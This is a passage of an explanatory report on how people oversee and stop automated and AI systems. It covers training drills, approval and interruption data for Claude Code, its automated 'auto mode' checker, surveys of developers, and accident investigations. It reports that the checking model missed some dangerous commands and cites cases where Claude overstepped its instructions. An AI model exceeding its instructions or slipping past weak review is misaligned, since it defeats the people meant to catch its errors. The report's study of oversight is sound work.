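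Three pilot studies took place in 2024. The first was at a company in Milan, where 13 employees spent half a day considering an assistant that the company was developing to search its internal documents. Each employee wrote down the risks and chose the most important one, then did the same for recommendations. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading their notes aloud while the others wrote down what they heard. Nobody could comment or explain. Each participant then picked out a recommendation by somebody else, and small groups worked towards a shared ranking. The groups were asked to look for rare but valuable suggestions as well as common ones.

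The other two pilots took 90 minutes each and left out the final ranking. Twenty people at a research workshop considered a fictional university's AI tutor, and 15 students considered a chatbot that would advise students like themselves.

The Milan company's employees rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for both comfort and usefulness, and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection. The company used a report of their recommendations when developing the assistant further. Workshop participants tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that the topic felt theoretical to these participants, whereas the Milan employees expected to work with the assistant. This suggests that trainers should use the system that their trainees oversee.

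Reading aloud in turn also let everyone be heard, which could help a junior employee raise a concern. But some employees in Milan were uneasy about having people of different ranks in the circle, and one participant suggested making the answers anonymous.

These exercises may help people interpret a situation and accept responsibility for it. We can't tell from the pilots whether the exercises lead to better interventions, because no participant supervised a running system or had a chance to stop one. The pilots also had no comparison group, the researchers moderated the sessions themselves, and each group did the exercise only once, although Crafa and Scantamburlo say that regular practice is necessary. They also acknowledge that the effect on participants is hard to measure.

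A proper trial would have to be much larger than the three pilots, which had 48 participants altogether. Suppose operators stop a simulated machine in time in 50% of emergencies without the exercises and in 65% with them, a substantial improvement. If each operator faced one emergency, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Interfaces that make people think first

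A designer can also try to make people think at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions, in an experiment with 199 people. The participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its advice only if they asked for it, some had to decide for themselves first, and some had to wait for it.

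People accepted wrong advice less often with these measures than when they saw only the recommendation and an explanation. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective one.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment did no better overall when they judged first, and they abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Making someone form an opinion is of limited use if she can't tell which of two opinions is right. A designer could combine the pause with something she can check, such as the supplier's account number shown beside the one the agent proposes to pay.

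These results concern how people decide while the measure is in place. It would count as training only if people kept a habit from it when using an ordinary interface, and neither experiment tested that. A pause before each decision also has to be short, or absent, when the right response is to stop something at once.

### Proposals for preserving an overseer's skill

People who have learned to intervene can lose the ability while automation does the work, and the loss can affect some skills and not others. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who still carried out repairs themselves got better at keeping the life-support system stable by hand, while students whose aid carried out the repairs did not improve in the same way. All the groups could still diagnose faults. Manzey and colleagues think a few hours in a laboratory may understate what happens over years.

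This gives some support to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that people overseeing AI agents should regularly do the underlying work without AI. A programmer who reviews an agent's code would write some code herself, and a clerk would check some invoices from scratch. Mitchell and colleagues argue that without this practice, an organisation may end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

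They would also train people to recognise which errors to expect, to distinguish a fluent answer from a correct one, and to notice when their own attention is fading. The last of these may be hard, since the students who looked at a reading without taking it in thought they had checked it. Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work, which protect a tired reviewer even if she doesn't know she is tired.

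Employers could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. Reviewers who know their employer is timing them can leave a page open longer without reading it. The overseer should not benefit from approving the agent's work, and her employer should not set targets for how much she approves.

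Mitchell and colleagues assembled these proposals from earlier research and did not test them on people supervising agents. They recommend using several together, which would make it harder to tell which ones work.

### A drill for someone who supervises an agent

The clerk who supervises the invoice-paying agent could practise for an hour on a copy of the agent connected to a dummy bank. She would first write two if-then plans, including the one about accounts that aren't in the supplier's record, and rehearse each response once. The agent would then work through a batch of invoices while she answers email, so that other work competes for her attention.

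The trainer has prepared four cases. In the first, the agent pays a fraudulent account without raising an alarm. In the second, it raises an alarm but gives the wrong reason. In the third, the payment looks odd but is correct, so the trainee can't succeed by stopping everything. In the fourth, a colleague playing the finance manager tells her to let a suspicious payment through because the supplier is waiting. She has to object, repeat the objection, and then stop the payment.

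Before the trainee opens a supplier's record, she says which account number she expects to find. When she stops a payment, she also cancels it at the dummy bank, and the trainer times her until the cancellation takes effect. She learns the results immediately afterwards.

| Part of the drill | What it should improve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| If-then plans | Noticing, deciding and acting | Many tests with other goals; their use here is an inference |
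| A missed fraud and a wrong explanation | Noticing and interpreting | Simulator experiments with students by Bahner and colleagues and Manzey and colleagues |
| Stating the expected account number | Interpreting | Inference from people who looked at readings without taking them in |
| The manager's objection | Deciding and acting | Conflicting results from simulated operations; the transfer to AI agents is an inference |
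| Cancelling the payment at the bank | Acting, and making sure the action takes effect | Inference |
| Immediate results | Noticing and interpreting | Programmers found more hidden defects after seeing their results, but may have come to expect them |

The benefit of combining the parts of the drill is also an inference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that research on how people actually oversee AI systems is only beginning, and that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. The parts of the drill could interfere with each other. Saying the account number aloud might improve the clerk's checking but slow her down when she should stop a payment at once.

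A company could test the drill by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its clerks and planting errors in both groups' work a month later. The test should count needless stops as well as missed frauds, and include some types of fraud that the drill didn't cover. Some practice sessions should contain no fraud. Otherwise the clerks will learn to expect fraud in every session, when their normal work doesn't always include it.

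## What is observed in systems already in use

Companies that run coding agents can see from their records how often users approve an action or interrupt the agent during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

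People who had used Claude for fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

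Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of its stops, and most of its users' interruptions, had little to do with danger. Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval before acting in 11%. About a third of users' interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% came when users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude sorted the stops and interruptions into these categories. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

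### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some people who switched off approvals may have done so only because they disliked the default.

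A rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 turns in 100 could reflect better supervision or worse. Suppose a new user interrupts 5 turns in 100 when 6 are going wrong, so she catches 83% of those turns. A year later she interrupts 9 in 100. If 10 are going wrong by then, she catches 90%, but if her tasks have become harder and 30 are going wrong, she catches only 30%. Anthropic's records include both interruption rates, but nobody knows how many turns should have been interrupted. Some interruptions may also have come too late, for instance just after the agent had deleted a database.

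Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can therefore fall as an agent improves. Among the company's customers, however, people were involved in at most 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on the most complex, so they were less involved where mistakes were probably harder to spot.

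### Approving almost everything

When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them.

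Two other findings suggest that many users approve by habit. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they have a whole proposal to consider. Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

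The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous.

The company ran the test to justify a new product, "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. That model blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval but points out that 11% still got through. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the checking model missed 17%. Anthropic said then that someone who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off with auto mode. In August 2026 the company made auto mode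 the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. Claude Code now returns to manual approval after the checking model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it sees. This is higher than the approval rate among Claude Code's users, but neither rate reveals much about the quality of the review.

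With either product, users get fewer routine requests, so they tire less but also get less practice at judging them. Nobody has published data on how well people handle the few requests that still reach them.

### What developers say they do

Independent researchers don't have access to these records, so they have to ask users. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues suspect is an underestimate. About seven in ten said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works.

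The other survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), covers 203 developers. Their reasons for intervening agree with Anthropic's records. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only about a third intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command, so supervisors of coding agents get more practice at correcting the work than at preventing damage.

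Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one of these kinds without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. An agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so even a thorough code review would miss it.

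Developers who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who were unaware of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action. These are associations, and people who know about the problems may differ in other ways, but the findings fit the experiments in which a warning alone failed to make people check.

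How much freedom a developer gives an agent depends more on the developer than on the work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, and differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. A company therefore can't assume that its riskiest work gets the closest supervision.

Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, and neither sample is representative. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. Counting approvals and interruptions also leaves out supervision that happens at other times. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers start supervising when they configure the agent and plan the task, and continue through checking the result. Some users would prefer to supervise at several stages. In a survey of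 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Reported harms that nobody stopped

Software agents are too new to have a long record, but people have been reporting harm from other AI systems for years. Perez, whose survey of stopping laws appears above, also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of these because AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

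In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing it after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff within the system. The rest came from institutions, such as a company withdrawing its product or a court or agency ordering a halt. The classification has no separate category for an operator who steps in at the controls, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

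Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. Trained and willing people might have made a difference in the 340 cases where somebody had the means to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology was missing or nobody had the authority to require its use.

| Type of harm | Authority was missing | Technology was missing | Share where authority was missing |
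|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

In 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, technology was the missing element. Fifteen of those 30 cases involved vehicles and only six involved software agents, so the result is mostly about machines that move.

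The share of incidents with a stop rose with the system's autonomy, from 18% for tools that don't act on their own to 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 32% for autonomous ones. Perez can't say whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. Regulation may also contribute, since driverless cars and aircraft have regulators with the power to take them out of service, while tools for making fake images usually don't.

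The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. The overall no-stop rate is therefore more reliable than the table. Perez resolved the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided those involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases the models had agreed on, and changed five. One of his rules has a large effect on the table. It treats harm from AI-generated content spread through online platforms as a gap in the law, although reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either.

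Like accident reports, the database misses most successful interventions. If an incident that somebody stopped were only a tenth as likely to be recorded as one that ran its course, the 241 recorded stops would represent 2,410 real ones, and the share of incidents with no stop would be 29% instead of 80%. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the database's 80% can't be used to estimate how often people fail to stop AI systems.

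### The stop cord at Toyota

Workers in car factories have long stopped machines as part of their daily work. A worker on a Toyota assembly line who sees a defect or falls behind pulls a cord above the line or, in some plants, presses a button. A light and a tune call the team leader, who looks after only a handful of workers. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation. If the leader solves the problem before then, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise that part of the line halts.

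Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992) reports that a worker at the company's Kentucky plant pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of these pulls stopped the line. At that rate, the leader of a four-person team would answer a call roughly every ten minutes. Toyota pays for leaders to have time to answer these calls, while the reviewer in the earlier example, who gets 44 flags an hour, has far less time for each one.

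The cord also makes it easy to intervene. The worker only has to suspect a problem, because a more experienced person decides whether it justifies a stop. She learns within a minute or so whether she was right, and a needless pull seldom reduces output. She therefore gets regular practice in noticing problems and acting on them.

Workers may not pull the cord even when they have one. Press reports in the 2000s said that workers pulled it about 2,000 times a week at the Kentucky plant, but only about twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. The reports blamed decades of mistrust between workers and managers. The figures are rough and the plants differ in size, but size can't account for a thousandfold difference, and it's unlikely that the Ford workers had almost no problems to report.

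A company could copy the delay for AI agents. When a clerk doubts a payment, the agent could hold that payment while a colleague checks it, and keep processing the others. But the assembly worker has two advantages that someone supervising an agent often lacks. She has the defect in front of her, and she has done the job by hand hundreds of times that week.

### Permission to stop, and why people hold back

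Many companies in oil and gas, construction and other hazardous industries give their workers stop-work authority. Anyone on site, including a contractor, may halt a job that looks unsafe, and the company promises not to punish a stop made in good faith. Work resumes once a supervisor has dealt with the concern. Companies seldom publish how often people use this authority, and the number would be as hard to interpret as Anthropic's figures on interruptions, because a site with no stops may be safe or may have workers who are afraid to stop work.

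Surveys and interviews help to tell these apart. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, consultants surveyed its crew. About 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the US national commission that investigated the disaster. The question was about other people's fears, so it doesn't show that 46% would have kept quiet, though a worker who thinks her colleagues are afraid has a reason to be careful too.

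Blame is only one reason people hesitate to stop work; stopping also causes delay. A study of stop-work decisions by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) takes its title from a worker's remark: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". Developers make the same complaint about requests from their agents. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that reading them defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Each delay is small, but such requests come up far more often than decisions to halt a drilling job.

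People may also be unsure whether they are allowed to stop a system. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that companies put people in the loop without giving them the authority to object. He wants a named person who can "push the red button" without being penalized. This is one consultant's opinion, but it is consistent with what happened at the car plants, where workers had the same cord but used it very differently. The article also cites a Deloitte report in which only 21% of respondents said their company had a mature model for governing AI agents. Elsewhere, an employee who sees an agent go wrong may not know whom to call.

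### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals have decades of records on how people respond when software flags a possible problem with their decisions. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the system may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts.

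That looks like the disuse that false alarms cause in the laboratory, but an override can be right. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, of which clinicians overrode about 53%. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, they report that about half of the overrides they assessed were appropriate. The average conceals a large difference between kinds of alert:

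| Kind of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, perhaps because many recorded allergies are mild or out of date, and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that monitored only override rates would miss this difference, and might remove both kinds of alert as a nuisance or keep both as they are. It ought to cut back the allergy alerts and find out why clinicians ignore the kidney alerts.

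Someone had to review the patients' records to discover this. Companies could similarly have an expert re-examine a sample of agents' approved and rejected requests, which would supply the information missing from Anthropic's approval rates.

### Calls for help from driverless cars

Driverless taxis usually initiate the request for human help. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its taxi service, told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars needed remote assistance every four to five miles. Staff advised the car on where to go but didn't steer it. Cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time they were on the road, and Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

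At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, a car that calls an assistant every four and a half miles calls about every 18 minutes. Each session lasts 20 to 45 seconds, so each car needs help about 2% to 4% of the time. Twenty cars would produce about one call a minute. One assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would be busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%). At the upper end, a second car would often have to wait, even on an ordinary day.

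Some commentators took the figure as proof that the cars weren't really driverless. Cruise replied that its cars often called before they were sure they needed help. If so, a high rate might reflect a cautious car, and a company could lower it by making its cars ask too late. Judging a system by its calls also requires knowing how often it should have called and didn't. Regulators could look for these missed calls in collisions and in cases where a car blocked the road, but Cruise's figures don't include them.

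Remote assistants at least get constant practice, like the operators Bainbridge described who deal with frequent alarms. As the cars improve, the calls will become rarer and probably harder to handle.

### When the AI is switched off again

Few studies of systems in use have tested whether people lose skills while an AI helps them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, tested this in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

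The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the whole decline, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

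The study's design can't establish that using the software made doctors find fewer growths when they worked without it. Nobody assigned the doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. For example, the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors find fewer growths when they are hurried. Once the centres had the software, they also didn't choose at random which patients to examine without it, so those patients may have had fewer growths to find.

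The examinations with the software partly support these objections. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without it. Lost skill does not easily explain this, because the software was there to help. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower the rates both with and without the software.

Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have come to expect the software to point things out, and searched the screen less actively when it was off. Feedback might correct that change in attention sooner than it would restore a lost skill. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to work without the software for a few weeks at a time, and record where they look as well as what they find.

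## What accident and incident reports show

Company records show how often people intervene but rarely why an intervention failed. After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct events second by second and identify which of the five steps went wrong: noticing, interpreting, deciding, acting or taking effect.

### Riders who did not press the button

At about 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of a descending escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck. The escalator kept running for more than 20 minutes, although it had a red stop button at each end.

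Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on NBC Boston and the Boston Globe, reports that surveillance video shows more than a dozen people passing him. Two briefly tried to help, but no one pressed the button. An employee of the transit authority, the MBTA, stopped the escalator at 5:21. By then the man had no pulse, and he died ten days later.

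Accounts of the emergency call differ. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, a passer-by called 911 after about 18 minutes, which brought the staff. Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived. The district attorney was still investigating, so the timeline comes from press accounts instead of an official report.

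The video can't show what anyone was thinking, but most of the riders probably noticed a man lying at the foot of the escalator. Some may have thought he was drunk or asleep, which would be a failure to interpret. Others may have assumed that staff were on their way, which would be a failure to decide. The two who tried to help either didn't know about the button or didn't think of it. In the bystander model, they had taken responsibility but didn't know the right form of help.

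On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and she fell. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the stop button. She injured only her hand. The person who pressed the button was close to it and may have heard about the earlier death. In June, the neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) had also advised people to look for the stop buttons as they approach an escalator, which makes them quicker to find in an emergency. One case can't show whether publicity, advice or the rider's position explains the successful stop.

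### A distracted operator and a car that held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

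| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Is still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
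| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Has her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control when she steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had detected her early but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

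The engineers had added the one-second delay because a test car that braked hard for every false alarm would itself be dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Once it ended, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

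The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, but even a driver expecting a brake signal needs about 0.7 seconds to respond. If the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 mph instead of 39. This estimate ignores the short time brakes take to reach full force.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. Ordinary drivers need 1.5 seconds to respond when an object suddenly moves into their path, so the operator could probably have prevented the crash, but perhaps with little time to spare.

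The operator had been streaming a video throughout the trip and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, it had started sending out cars with one operator instead of two.

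Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Someone who read only the probable cause might blame the operator alone, making her a moral crumple zone. She failed to notice the danger, but Uber had removed other people and systems that might have noticed or acted. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, monitored the driver's gaze in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the one-second delay.

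### A car that moved again after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by an engineering consultancy.

- About 0.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, the pedestrian entered its lane. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the taxi did not brake.
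- The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel.
- It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.
- At 1.83 seconds, it moved off to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.
- Within five seconds of the impact, remote assistants connected and saw that it was already pulling over.
- It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but with a person under the car, the safe action was to stay where it was. Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition", which, as Koopman points out, means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the least risk.

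The taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, so the remote assistants had no chance to prevent the second movement. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited for them to approve any further movement. UN Regulation 157 similarly requires automated lane-keeping systems to wait for the driver. Waiting would have blocked the lane for a while, but the assistants connected within about three seconds of the first stop.

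The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's legs, which triggered a restricted driving mode. Her feet and lower legs had been visible to one of its cameras throughout. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Communication between people also failed. The remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out early the next morning. According to Cruise, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash.

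### Pilots who were expected to respond at once

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had minutes to respond, compared with seconds for the Uber operator and the Cruise assistants. The aircraft's MCAS software adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. In both accidents, the left sensor's reading was far higher than the right one's, and MCAS activated when it shouldn't have.

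The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing expected pilots to respond to an unwanted tail movement. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the movement and take "immediate action". It tested their responses in a simulator, but reproduced only the tail movement and its direct effects. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also caused conflicting speed and altitude readings and set off the stall warning, which vibrates the control column. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

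On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew reversed this with switches on the control wheel, and about five seconds later MCAS began again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, though only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board.

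In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 got closer to the right solution. After MCAS activated a second time, they discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the tail, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the tail was still set to push the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. The data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

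The Lion Air pilots repeatedly responded to the symptom without disabling its cause, so they mainly had trouble interpreting the problem. The Ethiopian pilots appear to have found the right switches, but using them did not return the aircraft to a state they could easily control. A faster first response alone would probably not have been enough in either case.

A different Lion Air crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's last flight before the crash. After several activations, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tail. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight, and the captain reported several alerts to an engineer.

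The earlier crew's success shows that pilots could handle the fault, but not that most would. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can cause, and that aircraft help pilots identify the most urgent action. It didn't try to judge the accident pilots. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, believed the assumptions used to certify the aircraft did not match what these crews experienced when several alarms went off at once.

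### More requests than people could answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 electricity customers in San Francisco, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out traffic lights across a third of the city.

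Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog developed, and the delays added to the congestion.

The cars had detected something unusual and requested human help, as their designers intended, but the people responding couldn't make decisions fast enough. If one assistant takes 30 seconds to answer each request and 20 cars send requests at once, the last car waits ten minutes.

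Stopping was also the wrong safe state in some places where cars waited. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told a hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency workers. The cars' and the firefighters' ways of getting help therefore failed at the same time.

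IoT Insider reports that Waymo introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. As the power cut continued, the company told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo later began updating the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. This could reduce the number of confirmation requests in another power cut, but an earthquake might lead to different ones. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake too.

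### Nine days to trace an attack

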